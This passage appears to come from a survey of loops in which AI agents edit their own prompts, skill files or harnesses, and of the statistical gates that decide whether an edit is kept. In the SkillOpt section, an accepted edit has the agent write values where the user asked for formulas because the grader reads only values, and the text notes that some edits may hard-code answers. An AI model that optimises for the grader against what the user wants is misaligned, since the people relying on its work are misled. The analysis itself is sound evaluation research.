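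A second explanation is that the gate, by design, admitted rules without measuring their effects. This best explains how useless rules could get in. But the study has no run with a gate that measured effects, and measuring them would have been difficult. The number of review comments varies so much between identical runs that detecting a change of 0.2 comments per pull request would take about 225 paired runs for each candidate rule. A gate that compared comments on one round's ten pull requests would mostly have selected rules based on noise.

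The agents may also have ignored the rules. To find out, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues planted rules whose effects are easy to see in the code. The agents put a required comment in 65% of the files they modified, but started the description with a required word in only 16% of the functions they changed. Both rules are short and explicit, though the second requires more actions. Nobody knows how often the agents followed the rules the loop had learned, because 31 of the 48 learned rules in the final lists are instructions to "verify" something, which leaves no trace in the code. About half of the 48 are also general good practice that a competent coding model may follow anyway.

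The last possible cause is the use of one model as both proposer and judge. The model rejected 26 of the 81 proposals it judged, though a model may well accept its own weak arguments. Having a different model judge the same 81 would be an easy test, but the study didn't include one. It also didn't include a loop that admitted all 89 proposals, so the results don't show whether this gate was better than no gate.

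Gullstrand Heander and colleagues propose specifying in advance which signal each rule will change, such as a recurring comment or a failing test. The Notary would then rerun the pull requests cited in the proposal, accept the rule only if the signal declines, and remove it when the effect fades. In the first version, the ledger recorded why each rule was added but not whether it later worked, so the loop had no basis for deleting any rules.

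### Reading first, then running

The sports system already combines the two kinds of check. A separate model audits each edit for evidence, scope and consistency, and rejects hard-coded examples. If the edit passes, the system runs the old and new harness on the same questions. An edit $\Delta$ to harness $H$ survives only if

$$\mathrm{Audit}(\Delta) = \text{pass} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Verify}(H, H + \Delta) = \text{pass}.$$

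The surviving edits then go into one harness together, which must beat the old one by more than the noise in the scores.

One edit was proposed after an agent gave three answers that went beyond the data it had retrieved. In one, it found no public information about a visit to China by the basketball player James Harden, but still stated that he had not travelled with his team. The old prompt let the agent answer without searching if it believed it knew the answer. The new one required it to search before giving any factual answer and to say so when the results didn't settle the question. An auditor can tell from reading the edit that it addresses the cause and contains no facts about particular players, but only a run could show that the mean score on held-out questions rose from 65.31 to 71.10. That gain doesn't measure the value of the audit, because the edit also had to pass the run.

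Fishchuk's Gradient Verification puts a very small run much earlier. It filters the written criticism from which ProTeGi, the optimiser of Pryzant and colleagues, writes its edits. Suppose prompt $p$ fails on document $d$ and a model writes criticism $g$. The procedure is:

1. Apply $g$ to $p$ to get a new prompt $p'$.
2. Run $p'$ on $d$ twice.
3. Keep the criticism and the new prompt only if both answers are correct.

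This check runs the edited prompt, so it isn't static, but it needs only one document. The second run makes it less likely that an edit passes by luck. Over ten identical runs with an unchanged prompt, the model gave both right and wrong answers on 16% of the documents.

Fishchuk tested the filter on 49 sustainability reports, with five rounds of optimisation in each case.

| Item to extract | Without the filter | With the filter |
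|---|---|---|
| The company's direct emissions | 76% | 80% |
| Whether an outside body checked its indirect emissions | 57% | 71% |
| The reporting period | 88% | 92% |

The gaps are two, seven and two reports. The two-report gaps could easily be noise. The seven-report gap is more promising, but it comes from a single optimisation run with each method. Dropping bad candidates early also saved enough evaluation to offset the resources the filter used, so total use stayed the same or fell by up to 30%.

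Correcting one document is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. A criticism that only gives the correct figure for that document would pass this filter, so the filter also needs a check for copied answers.

### The limits of reading

A static check can give good reasons to reject an edit. If an edit cites a comment that doesn't exist, its stated grounds are false, whatever its test score. If a file contains the answers to the test questions, its score on those questions is worthless. When an edit passes, the checks have found nothing wrong with its grounds, scope or wording.

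Whether an edit helps depends on whether the model follows the new text, whether following it corrects the failure, and whether it disturbs anything else. Reading the edit does not answer these questions. A careful reader of the two planted rules might have guessed that the agents would follow the first more often, but would be unlikely to guess that they would follow the first 65% of the time and the second 16%.

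Strict checks on evidence can also reject useful edits. OPRO's best instruction, which tells the model to take a deep breath, cites no evidence, and the false but useful rule about logic puzzles would fail a check of its grounds. Rejecting such edits may be right when people have to read and maintain the rules, or when future tasks could differ from the current ones. But the improvement lost this way can't be measured without running the rejected edits, and nobody ran the Notary's 34 rejected proposals.

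## How is an edit tested by running it?

Execution checks run the edited version and compare its results with the current version's. They differ mostly in which tasks they use and in how much an edit can make worse, in return for an improvement, and still pass.

### One step of SkillOpt

SkillOpt is a loop that improves a single skill file. Its designers, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLOPT*, are a different group from the one behind OPRO. They divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets. One model works on the tasks with the skill file in its prompt, and a second model, which may be a copy of the first, edits the file. With the default settings, a step runs like this:

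1. The agent attempts 40 training tasks. The loop records its messages, tool calls, final answers and scores.
2. The editing model reads the failures and the successes separately, in groups of eight, and proposes passages to add, replace or delete. Failures lead to new or corrected rules, and successes lead to edits that protect what already works. A group makes it easier to spot a recurring mistake than a single attempt does.
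3. The model merges the proposals and drops those that are duplicates, contradict each other or fit only one example. Corrections based on failures take priority.
4. It ranks the remaining edits by how useful it expects them to be, and the loop applies only the top four. This cap falls to two as the run goes on.
5. The agent attempts every validation task with the new file. The new file replaces the old one only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure.
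6. If the new file fails, the loop stores the rejected edits and the drop in score. The editing model receives this list for the rest of the current pass through the training tasks, so that it can avoid the same mistakes.

Only step 5 runs the edited file. Steps 2 to 4 rely on a model's reading of the records, so they share its weaknesses.

At the end of each pass, the loop also runs 20 training tasks with both the previous pass's file and the current one. It sorts the tasks into those that improved, got worse, still fail or still succeed. The editing model uses these results to write longer-term advice, which has to pass the same gate and goes in a section that ordinary edits can't change.

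In one of the benchmarks, the agent edits Excel workbooks. The starting file contained instructions to use Python's spreadsheet libraries and leave unrelated content alone. Accepted edits added instructions to inspect the actual workbook, fill the whole target range, and write calculated values instead of formulas, even when the task mentioned a formula. The last rule helps because the grader reads the values stored in the cells. A person who asked for a formula might well prefer one, but the gate judges edits only by the grader's score.

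SkillOpt accepted only one to four updates on each of six benchmarks, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the gate has a real effect. But some of the rejected updates may have been improvements too small for the gate to detect. For OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, *Branch2Skill* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a split aligned with SkillOpt's that has only 24 validation tasks. Each task is worth more than four percentage points, so an update that truly raises accuracy by two points could easily score no higher than the version it would replace.

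### What the gate compares

SkillOpt's gate compares only the candidate's total score with the current file's. A candidate that fixes two validation tasks and breaks none gets the same total as one that fixes twelve and breaks ten. A tied candidate could also have fixed several tasks and broken just as many.

For each of two training problems, Ren and colleagues' loop, Branch2Skill, explores a tree of alternative next steps and compares the best path with branches that split from it at a single point. Each branch matches the best path up to that point, so a difference in outcome is evidence about the choice made there. An editing model turns these comparisons into one new skill file, and the agent uses it on the validation tasks without the tree search. The loop keeps the file if none of the chosen validation metrics falls, even if none improves.

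The treatment of ties matters more than it might seem. Suppose an edit has no effect at all, the agent's results vary from run to run, and the loop runs both versions afresh. The edited version is then as likely to score higher as lower. If the chance of a tie is $q$, the useless edit passes with probability

$$\frac{1-q}{2} \text{ when ties fail}, \qquad \frac{1+q}{2} \text{ when ties pass.}$$

If a useless edit has a 20% chance of a tie and is otherwise equally likely to raise or lower the score, it passes 40% of the time when ties are rejected and 60% when they are accepted. Accepting ties can keep edits that help in rare situations, which a small validation set may not contain, but it also lets the file fill up with text that does nothing. Ren and colleagues limit this buildup by returning the version with the best validation score at the end, though that version can also contain useless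 passages.

A rule that no metric may fall is strict when there are several metrics. If a good edit has an 80% chance of not lowering each of three unrelated metrics, it passes all three only about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$).

It makes sense to measure a program's correctness and speed separately, because a fast program that gives wrong results is usually worthless. Suppose an edit halves a routine's running time but makes it return a wrong answer on one input in a thousand. A single score that averages accuracy and speed would go up. It is safer to compare speed only among programs that give correct results. FunSearch's evaluator worked in roughly this way, since it discarded programs with invalid output before it stored any scores. Speed also needs to be timed repeatedly, because the same program can take longer when the machine is busy.

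### A limit on regressions

A *regression*, a task that the old version solved and the new one fails, may be worse than a task that neither solves. This is plausible for the agents that *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve, which look up patients' data and place medication orders in electronic health records.

GRASP edits a small library of skills. After each batch of 48 training tasks, a model labels every failure by its mechanism, for example "omitted the date filter" instead of "wrong answer". It then writes up to four candidate edits, each of which adds, changes or removes one skill. The loop tests every candidate on a probe of up to 36 tasks from earlier in training, excluding the batch that prompted the edit. The agent had failed half of these tasks and solved the other half.

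The loop also reruns the current library on the probe, because an agent can fail a task today that it solved an hour ago. Among the formerly failed tasks, let $F_0$ be the number that the current library solves on this rerun, and $F(c)$ the number that candidate $c$ solves. Among the formerly solved tasks, let $R_0$ and $R(c)$ be the numbers that they fail. A candidate can pass only if

$$(F(c)-F_0)-(R(c)-R_0)>0 \quad \text{and} \quad R(c)\le R_0.$$

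The inequality on the left is the greedy rule in another form. With 18 formerly solved tasks, the candidate solves $F(c) + 18 - R(c)$ tasks in total and the current library solves $F_0 + 18 - R_0$. The difference is the expression on the left. GRASP adds the limit on regressions. If several candidates pass, the loop applies the one with the largest net gain. If that candidate caused any regressions, the skill writer can then narrow the conditions under which the new rule applies.

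GEPA, a prompt optimiser, first runs an edited prompt on the few training tasks that led to the edit. If the score on those tasks improves, GEPA scores the prompt on its validation tasks and adds it to a pool. Later edits start from prompts in the pool that have the best score so far on at least one validation task, so GEPA can keep working on prompts with different strengths. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average score.

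### An edit that fixes six tasks and breaks four

Suppose the current version solves 18 of 36 tasks. A proposed edit fixes six of the failures but breaks four of the successes, so the new version solves 20. Assume for now that rerunning the current version gives exactly the same results. The example is hypothetical, but the rules for judging the edit come from real loops, including the gate Xu and colleagues used to penalise regressions in their prompts.

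| Rule | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | 20 solved against 18 | Keep |
| Branch2Skill, with accuracy as its only metric | 20 solved against 18 | Keep |
| Branch2Skill, with a second metric that falls | One metric up, one down | Discard |
| Xu and colleagues' gate, in round 0 | $6/18 - 1.5 \times 4/18 = 0$, which must be above 0 | Discard |
| GRASP | Net gain of 2, but 4 regressions against 0 | Discard |
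| GEPA, if the edit passes the small batch and no other prompt solves the six tasks | Best so far on six tasks | Keep, alongside the old prompt |

Whether the edit is worth keeping depends partly on how good the agent already is. It fixes a third of the failures and breaks two ninths of the successes. If the agent solves a share $p$ of all tasks, and the same proportions hold elsewhere, overall accuracy changes by

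$$(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{6}{18} - p\cdot\tfrac{4}{18}.$$

This edit gains 5.6 points when the agent solves half of its tasks and nothing when it solves 60%. When the agent solves 90%, the edit loses almost 17 points, because few failures are left to fix and many successes can be broken. A balanced probe gives failures and successes equal weight, so an edit with a net gain on the probe can still make the agent worse in use. GRASP's limit on regressions protects against this, which matters most late in training, when the agent already solves most of its tasks.

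Rerunning the current library can also change GRASP's decision. Suppose that on the rerun, the current library solves two of the formerly failed tasks and fails four of the formerly solved ones. The candidate's results are the same as before, but now the net gain is four and the number of regressions has not risen, so the edit passes. This is reasonable because four failures among the formerly solved tasks are no sign of damage if the current library also produces four. However, the rule compares only counts, so the candidate's four failures could be on entirely different tasks from the current library's.

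On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated health records, GRASP raised the test accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%. Moll and colleagues report that skills written without a check did no better than having no skills. The testing took many runs, and the loop needed about 3.7 times as many model calls during training as the simplest alternatives. A strict limit on regressions could also block a change that is worth some temporary damage, such as replacing a poor procedure that happens to work on a few tasks.

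### Several edits in one bundle

SkillOpt's gate accepts or rejects up to four edits together. Suppose one edit solves four more validation tasks, a second changes nothing and a third breaks five tasks. If the effects add up, the bundle loses one task and the gate discards the useful edit with the others. If the harmful edit broke only one task, the bundle would gain three and the gate would keep all three edits. The list of rejected edits also records the drop in score for the bundle as a whole, which could steer the editing model away from the useful edit.

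On OfficeQA, one accepted bundle of edits expanded SkillOpt's file from 145 tokens to 883. Accuracy rose a lot, but the gain alone doesn't show which of the new passages were responsible, or whether some of them did harm.

Four edits can form 15 combinations. With 40 validation tasks, testing one combination takes 40 runs and testing all of them takes 600. Testing each edit alone takes 160, but can miss the interactions that Fishchuk found between instructions. GRASP avoids the problem by changing one skill at a time, but it can accept only one edit per batch.

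In *EVISKILL*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for useful edits in bundles that had failed validation. The bundles came from Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from individual attempts into patches for a skill. GPT-5.5 read each rejected bundle and chose up to three promising edits, which the loop applied to the previous skill. GPT-5.4-mini did better on the training tasks with the edited skill than with the previous one.

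This evidence is weaker than it looks because the full bundles had failed on validation tasks, while the selected edits only had to succeed on training tasks, including those that had inspired them. An edit that overfits one training task would do well on this test even though it was right to reject it. A fair comparison would also run the selected edits on the validation tasks or, better, on a fresh set.

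EVISKILL tests edits on both kinds of task. Each edit is linked to the moments in earlier attempts that prompted it. The loop restores the environment to its state just before one of these moments and lets the agent continue with the edited skill. A model then compares the new continuation with the old one and accepts the edit, rejects it or asks for a revision. Each replay is much shorter than a full task, and the loop replays at most three moments per edit. The loop then combines the accepted edits into one candidate, which must score strictly higher than the current skill on the validation tasks.

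Many edits failed on the tasks they came from. The model rejected or sent back 20.7% of them on simulated household tasks, 41.8% on tasks that use the interfaces of everyday apps, and 42.5% on simulated science experiments. All of these edits came from records of real attempts, but that did not make them effective.

Evidence from more tasks didn't help either, at least at this stage. On the app tasks, 69.4% of the evidence from two or more tasks led to an edit that survived the replay, compared with 79.1% of the evidence from a single task. The other two environments had a smaller gap in the same direction. Broad evidence isn't necessarily worse, because edits based on several tasks probably face more replays and so have more chances to fail. But a rule like the Notary's, which required the same problem in at least two places, doesn't seem able to replace a run.

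When a candidate fails validation, EVISKILL replays each of its edits separately on the current skill. Edits that pass go on a provisional list. The agent uses them in later training runs, but they enter the final skill only if a later candidate passes validation. Over 18 runs, the loop put 96 edits on this list, and 72.9% of them later entered an accepted skill. The others were still provisional when the runs ended.

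Zhou and colleagues conclude that rejected bundles often contain useful edits. But each new candidate starts with the provisional edits in place, and if it passes, they all enter the skill together. The 72.9% therefore depends on how often any later bundle passed, and some of these edits may have added nothing. To find out, one would have to rerun the final skill with each edit removed in turn.

### Testing a draft before submitting it

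In all of these loops, the proposer submits an edit and learns the result afterwards. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer try out drafts first. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, tries to resolve real issues in software projects, taken from the SWE-rebench collection. A larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, edits the agent's harness over six rounds, with 110 issues for training and 50 for validation.

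VERSE gives the proposer three tools. The first runs a draft on up to three training tasks, usually ones the draft is meant to fix. The second replays a recorded failure to check whether it happens again. The third changes one step of a failed attempt to test whether that step caused the failure. Before the proposer uses these tools, the system shortens the records by rerunning parts of a failed attempt and keeping only the steps that still produce the error. In one study, this cut the median record from 129 steps to 8.

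A draft counts as fixing a task only if the agent passes that task twice. If the agent has a 30% chance of passing by luck with a useless draft, its chance of passing twice is 9%. Requiring two passes also rejects some real fixes, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time with a good draft passes twice only 64% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to run a draft instead of rereading the records. Suppose a tool call failed because of either a timeout or wrong arguments, and each cause needs a different repair. Let $\lambda$ be the prior probability of a timeout. Let $\beta_0$ measure how well the existing evidence fits both causes, from 0 if it settles the question to 1 if it fits them equally well. However often the proposer rereads this evidence, its chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

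$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\beta_0^2.$$

If the causes are equally likely and $\beta_0 = 0.8$, the minimum is 16%. A run can provide new evidence. If check $j$ has an overlap of $\rho_j$, measured in the same way, then after $n$ checks the smallest achievable chance of error is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta_0 \prod_{j=1}^{n}\rho_j.$$

Two checks, each with an overlap of 0.5, lower this limit to 10%. This result depends on the checks being informative, and a real proposer that misreads them can do worse than the best possible decision. But finding faults by reading records is difficult. When Wang and colleagues planted faulty steps in records, a model named the right step or a neighbouring one only 57.3% of the time.

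Most drafts failed when the proposers tested them. Of the 170 draft tests in the 18 main runs, only 17 showed that the draft fixed a failing task it was meant to fix. In another 30, the draft passed only on tasks that the agent could already solve. The proposers also named the failing training tasks that each submitted edit should fix, and about one in ten of those tasks passed in the next training run. Some of these passes were probably luck too, because each came from a single run.

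The submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that appeared again on a rerun. Half of all the changes did not reappear, so a loop that relied on single runs would have given the proposer much false information about the effects of its edits. Some of the changes that did not reappear may still have been real, since a task whose chance of success rises from 20% to 60% after an edit will often pass once and then fail.

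With so many regressions, it makes sense to test a draft on tasks the agent already solves. The proposers rarely did so unless they could revise their own instructions and tools between rounds. Proposers with this ability included such a task in 34 of 81 draft tests, compared with 2 of 89 for those without it. The proposers that could revise themselves were also more likely to change a draft after a test showed it had fixed none of its targets (30 of 38 cases, compared with 42 of 74).

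The effect on final accuracy is less clear. On 108 new Python tasks, the starting harness resolved 34.0%. Meta-Harness, an existing loop, raised this to 39.2%, and a simple tool for testing drafts raised it to 39.8%. Letting the proposer revise itself without the tool gave 31.8%, and combining the two gave 41.0%. Each loop was run only once, and the final evaluation alone has a standard error of about one point, so the order of the better results could easily change if the loops were run again.

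Wang and colleagues then added VERSE to Meta-Harness and three other loops. With self-revision, VERSE was more accurate than the original loop in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. However, those comparisons come from only four pairs of runs, each measured on two test sets and at two points in the run. Without self-revision, VERSE scored below the original loop in 8 of the 16.

One of the four loops was Self-Harness, in which the same model works on the tasks and edits its own harness. It ended at 29.6%, below the starting harness, and adding VERSE with self-revision raised it to 34.9%. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all four loops to use the same models and budgets and kept only the way each presents evidence to the proposer, so the experiment did not test Self-Harness's own rule for accepting edits.

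Removing the draft tests from a loop called AHE, while keeping the shortened records, hardly changed accuracy, which went from 38.0% to 37.7%. The proposer in the full version had made little use of the tests. Its drafts failed all of the first nine tests, and it stopped running them after the second round.

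## When is a higher score evidence of a real improvement?

An agent's score can change a great deal when the agent itself has not changed. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) measured this by running an improvement loop with the editing step disabled. In each round, the gate ran the same agent twice, once as the current version and once as the proposed one, on 20 office tasks, such as listing a set of files and publishing an index of them. In the third round, an agent using the model GLM 5.3 solved 11 of the 20 tasks the first time and 6 the second time, so its score fell from 55% to 30%. In the first two rounds, it fell from 45% to 40% and from 60% to 45%.

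The gate treated each drop in score as the result of a bad edit and rolled the edit back. If the 30% score had come before the 55% score, the loop would have recorded a 25-point gain even though no edit had been made.

Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, at which a model should always pick its most likely next word, but the hosted models still gave different outputs from run to run. Over four passes through 40 other office tasks, an unchanged DeepSeek agent's scores varied by up to 17.5 points. On 40 coding tasks, they varied by between 5 and 12.5 points. In one run with editing switched on, the same accepted version scored 20.0% on one pass and 42.5% on the next.

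### How often the greedy rule keeps a useless edit

A *discordant pair* is a task on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the two versions differ on eight tasks and the edit has no real effect, so each of the eight is equally likely to favour either version. There are 256 equally likely patterns. In 70 of them the versions tie at four each, and the candidate comes out ahead in half of the rest:

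$$\Pr(\text{more wins than losses}) = \frac{256-70}{2 \times 256} = \frac{93}{256} \approx 36\%.$$

The greedy rule therefore keeps this useless edit about 36% of the time. If the loop tests ten such edits independently, it keeps at least one with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{163}{256}\right)^{10} \approx 99\%,$$

and it keeps between three and four on average. Edits in a real loop share validation tasks, so they aren't independent and the figure will differ, but the problem remains. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports the ones that happen to look good.

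A bigger validation set makes a harmful edit less likely to pass, but it makes an edit with no effect more likely to pass, because ties become rarer. With 80 discordant pairs instead of eight, an edit with no effect passes 46% of the time.

The bias gets worse when a loop generates several candidates and keeps the best. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of five points. The highest score will then be, on average, about 7.7 points above their true level. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

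### Comparing the versions task by task

A gate can get more information from the same runs by comparing the two versions on each task. A *win* is a task that only the candidate solves, the reverse of a regression. The change in total score is the number of wins minus the number of regressions, so wins can hide regressions.

*TimeEvo* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with an agent that answers questions about time series, such as whether a set of measurements contains an anomaly. The agent criticised and revised its own answers once, across ten kinds of question. Of the 147 answers it changed, 49 went from wrong to right, 56 from right to wrong, and 42 from one wrong answer to another. The overall score changed by less than one point.

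A paired test asks how often chance alone would produce a record at least as good as the one observed. If the edit has no effect, each discordant pair is a fair coin flip, so the calculation needs only the binomial distribution. With five wins and three losses the answer is

$$p = \frac{56+28+8+1}{256} = \frac{93}{256} \approx 0.36,$$

which is the 36% from the earlier example, since five or more wins out of eight is exactly what the greedy rule requires. With eight wins and no losses, $p = 1/256 \approx 0.004$. At the usual limit of 0.05, the gate keeps the second edit and rejects the first.

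Pairing removes noise from task difficulty, because both versions face the same tasks, but it doesn't remove the variation between runs of a single agent. In one of Li and colleagues' control runs, an unchanged DeepSeek agent solved 26 of 40 coding tasks on one pass and 21 on the next. The reported regression rate implies that it lost eight tasks and gained three. If the passes had come in the opposite order, it would have gained eight and lost three, and the greedy rule would have accepted the 12.5-point gain, while an exact paired test would have rejected it ($p = 0.11$).

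### SAGE: a test with a penalty for regressions

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a gate from this test to replace the greedy one in SkillOpt, the loop that edits a single skill file. Let $w$ be the number of wins, $\ell$ the number of regressions and $n_S$ the number of validation tasks that the current skill solves. SAGE accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

$$w-\lambda\ell>0, \qquad \Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(w+\ell,\tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)\ge w\right]<\alpha, \qquad \frac{\ell}{n_S}\le\tau.$$

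The first condition counts each regression as $\lambda$ lost wins, with $\lambda$ at least 1. The second is the exact binomial test. When $\lambda = 1$, the test assumes a win probability of one half, as above. When $\lambda = 2$, it assumes two thirds, because an edit has to win two thirds of its discordant pairs to break even. This change raises the p-value for seven wins and one loss from 0.035 to 0.20, which fails at the 0.05 level. For eight wins and no losses, the p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.039, which still passes.

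The third condition limits the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. If the current skill solves 20 tasks and $\tau$ is 0.1, an edit with three regressions fails no matter how many wins it has. With $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ all set to 1, the conditions reduce to the greedy rule.

Wang and colleagues compared the two gates in 20 settings, pairing each of five benchmarks with four models. SkillOpt's proposer wrote all the edits, and both gates received the same number of them. The regression rate is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. It was lower with SAGE in 19 settings, falling to zero in 13 of them, and the same in one. On OfficeQA with DeepSeek-V4, it fell from 42.8% to 0%, and the final score rose from 32.93 to 45.12. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 settings, by an average of 8.73 points.

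The scores are better evidence than the regression rates, because a gate that rejects edits for causing regressions will almost automatically show fewer of them. Wang and colleagues also ran a version with the per-task comparison but without the significance test. This version accounted for 6.20 of the 8.73 points, and the test added the other 2.53. So most of the benefit seems to come from counting regressions against an edit, and less from testing whether its results could be due to chance.

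An advantage in all 20 settings is hard to attribute to noise, but its size is uncertain. Wang and colleagues tuned the three thresholds on held-out data, while the greedy gate has nothing to tune. They report neither the values they chose nor any repeated runs.

### PACE: testing an edit by betting on it

An ordinary paired test requires the number of tasks to be fixed in advance, which wastes tasks when the answer is clear early. But checking the $p$-value after every task and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05 accepts useless edits too often. By the thirteenth discordant pair, this procedure will have accepted a useless edit 8% of the time, and the rate keeps growing as more pairs come in.

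PACE, which dates from June 2026, a few months before SAGE, avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets:

1. The gate starts with a wealth of 1.
2. It runs both versions on a task and ignores the result if they both succeed or both fail.
3. On each discordant pair, it bets half of its current wealth that the candidate is the one that succeeded. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
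4. It accepts the edit as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the edit.

Eight straight wins are enough ($1.5^8 \approx 25.6$), but seven are not ($1.5^7 \approx 17.1$). If the candidate loses once, it needs ten wins ($1.5^{10} \times 0.5 \approx 28.8$), because nine would leave the wealth at 19.2. With two losses it needs eleven.

If the edit is useless, the wealth is equally likely to grow or shrink by half on each bet, so its average stays at 1 however long the betting continues. If more than one useless edit in 20 reached a wealth of 20, those edits alone would push the average above 1. The gate therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting a particular useless edit, no matter when it stops. This limit applies to each edit separately, so a run that tests hundreds of useless edits can still accept several.

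ZayxShawn tested the gate on prompts for solving GSM8K's school math problems with three small Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters). Each loop used the same 40 validation problems throughout. ZayxShawn then checked every accepted edit on 120 other problems that played no part in the decisions. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on those 120 problems didn't rise, and as harmful if it fell.

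In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so the loop had one real improvement to find, which was to remove it. The smallest model couldn't do the problems even without the instruction, so only the other two took part. These are averages over five runs:

| Model | Gate | Edits kept per run | False | Harmful | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
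| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion | Fixed-size paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
| 3 billion | Fixed-size paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

The 20-point gap at 3 billion parameters is uncertain because the greedy runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points. PACE did no better than the fixed-size paired test, but it has the advantage of being able to stop early. It used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule. The experiment was also easy for any paired test. Eight straight wins are enough to accept an edit, and one that raises accuracy by 57 points produces around 23 more wins than losses on 40 problems.

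The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output vary. Over three runs per model, the greedy rule kept between 13 and 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE kept one edit in three runs with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest, and accuracy stayed within about a point of its starting value. Based on the reported false rates, both edits appear to have been false, compared with dozens of false edits under the greedy rule.

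Results on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions followed the same pattern. But all of these results come from one author, one family of small models, and three to five runs per setting. The labels are also approximate, since an edit that truly helps by one point can easily show no gain on 120 problems.

### What a strict gate misses

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For a gate, it is the probability of keeping an edit that really helps. Validation sets in these loops are often so small that strict gates have very little power. The following figures are calculated for three hypothetical edits, each tested once on 40 tasks.

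| True effect of the edit | Greedy rule keeps it | Exact paired test at 0.05 keeps it | PACE keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 10% of tasks, breaks 10% | 43% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Fixes 15%, breaks 5% | 90% | 26% | 8% |
| Fixes 40%, breaks none | 100% | 100% | over 99% |

The middle edit adds ten percentage points, a gain most people who maintain an agent would welcome. With 40 tasks, the exact test rejects it about three times in four, and PACE rejects it more than nine times in ten. With 200 tasks, the exact test would keep it more than nine times in ten. On OfficeQA's 24 validation tasks, even an edit with no losses needs five wins, a gain of 21 percentage points, to get a p-value below 0.05.

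More tasks don't always help PACE, because its bets are too large. A win doesn't fully make up for a loss, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the discordant pairs. An edit that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but its wealth tends to shrink. PACE would accept such an edit less than half of the time, even with unlimited tasks. Betting a fifth of the wealth each time would solve this, though the edit would then need around 150 discordant pairs for its wealth to reach 20.

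In one of ZayxShawn's own experiments, PACE's stricter rule gained less than the greedy rule. The prompt contained a milder harmful instruction, and removing it raised the score by about 18 points. The greedy rule gained 18 points, even though 17% of the edits it kept were harmful, and PACE gained 14.

Which rule is better depends on how many proposals are real improvements and how much harm a useless edit does. Suppose one proposal in ten is the ten-point edit from the table, roughly the rate at which draft tests in VERSE showed a fix, and the other nine have no net effect. Only 19% of the edits the greedy rule keeps would be real improvements, compared with 59% for the exact test. But the greedy rule would keep the real improvement 90% of the time, compared with 26% for the exact test. If the useless edits truly do nothing, the greedy loop ends up with the better agent and a much longer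 prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model in the second experiment accumulated 13 false edits per run with no measurable loss.

A strict gate is therefore easiest to justify when useless edits do slight harm, when they interfere with each other, or when a person has to read and maintain the result. It is hard to justify when real gains are small and the artifact is easy to clean up later. ZayxShawn similarly recommends a looser threshold or more validation tasks when missing an improvement is worse than keeping a useless edit.

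### Did the validation evidence predict the outcome?

TimeEvo offers a way to check a gate's decisions against later results. Its loop groups the time series agent's mistakes by cause and writes small programs that compute whatever measurement was missing, such as how far one stretch of a series differs from the next. The gate then decides on the new tools as one library. With $h$ wins, $m$ losses and $n$ validation questions, it calculates a lower bound on the gain:

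$$\frac{h-m}{n}-1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{h+m}}{n}.$$

The library passes if this is above zero. Since $n$ cancels, the condition is $h-m>1.96\sqrt{h+m}$, and the size of the validation set matters only because it limits the number of discordant pairs. Three wins and no losses is not enough to pass, but four wins and no losses is. With so few pairs, this test is slightly more lenient than the exact test.

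Yang and colleagues added a looser rule for single-round runs, which produced all of their main results. Under this rule, a library can also pass if its wins exceed its losses by at least three questions and at least 2% of the validation set, as long as it spoils no more than 10% of the answers. This makes a useless library much more likely to pass. With 400 validation questions and 52 discordant pairs, it would pass about one time in six.

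In the main runs, every library with a positive lower bound improved accuracy on the test questions. One library that passed only under the looser rule lowered accuracy by 1.27 points, or two questions out of 158. The gate also rejected a library that would have raised accuracy by 5.00 points. Yang and colleagues found this by running rejected libraries on the test set too, without using the results for any decision.

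They also compared the full method with variants that had parts removed or replaced, on two tasks with 400 validation and 400 test questions each. Some of these variants had no gate, so their libraries went into use whatever the evidence. Seven runs, the first with the full method and the other six with variants, show how the evidence and the outcome compare:

| Validation wins and losses | Lower bound (points) | Change on the test questions (points) |
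|---|---|---|
| 69 and 20 | +7.63 | +16.25 |
| 22 and 9 | +0.52 | −0.50 |
| 46 and 32 | −0.83 | +6.25 |
| 8 and 6 | −1.33 | +3.25 |
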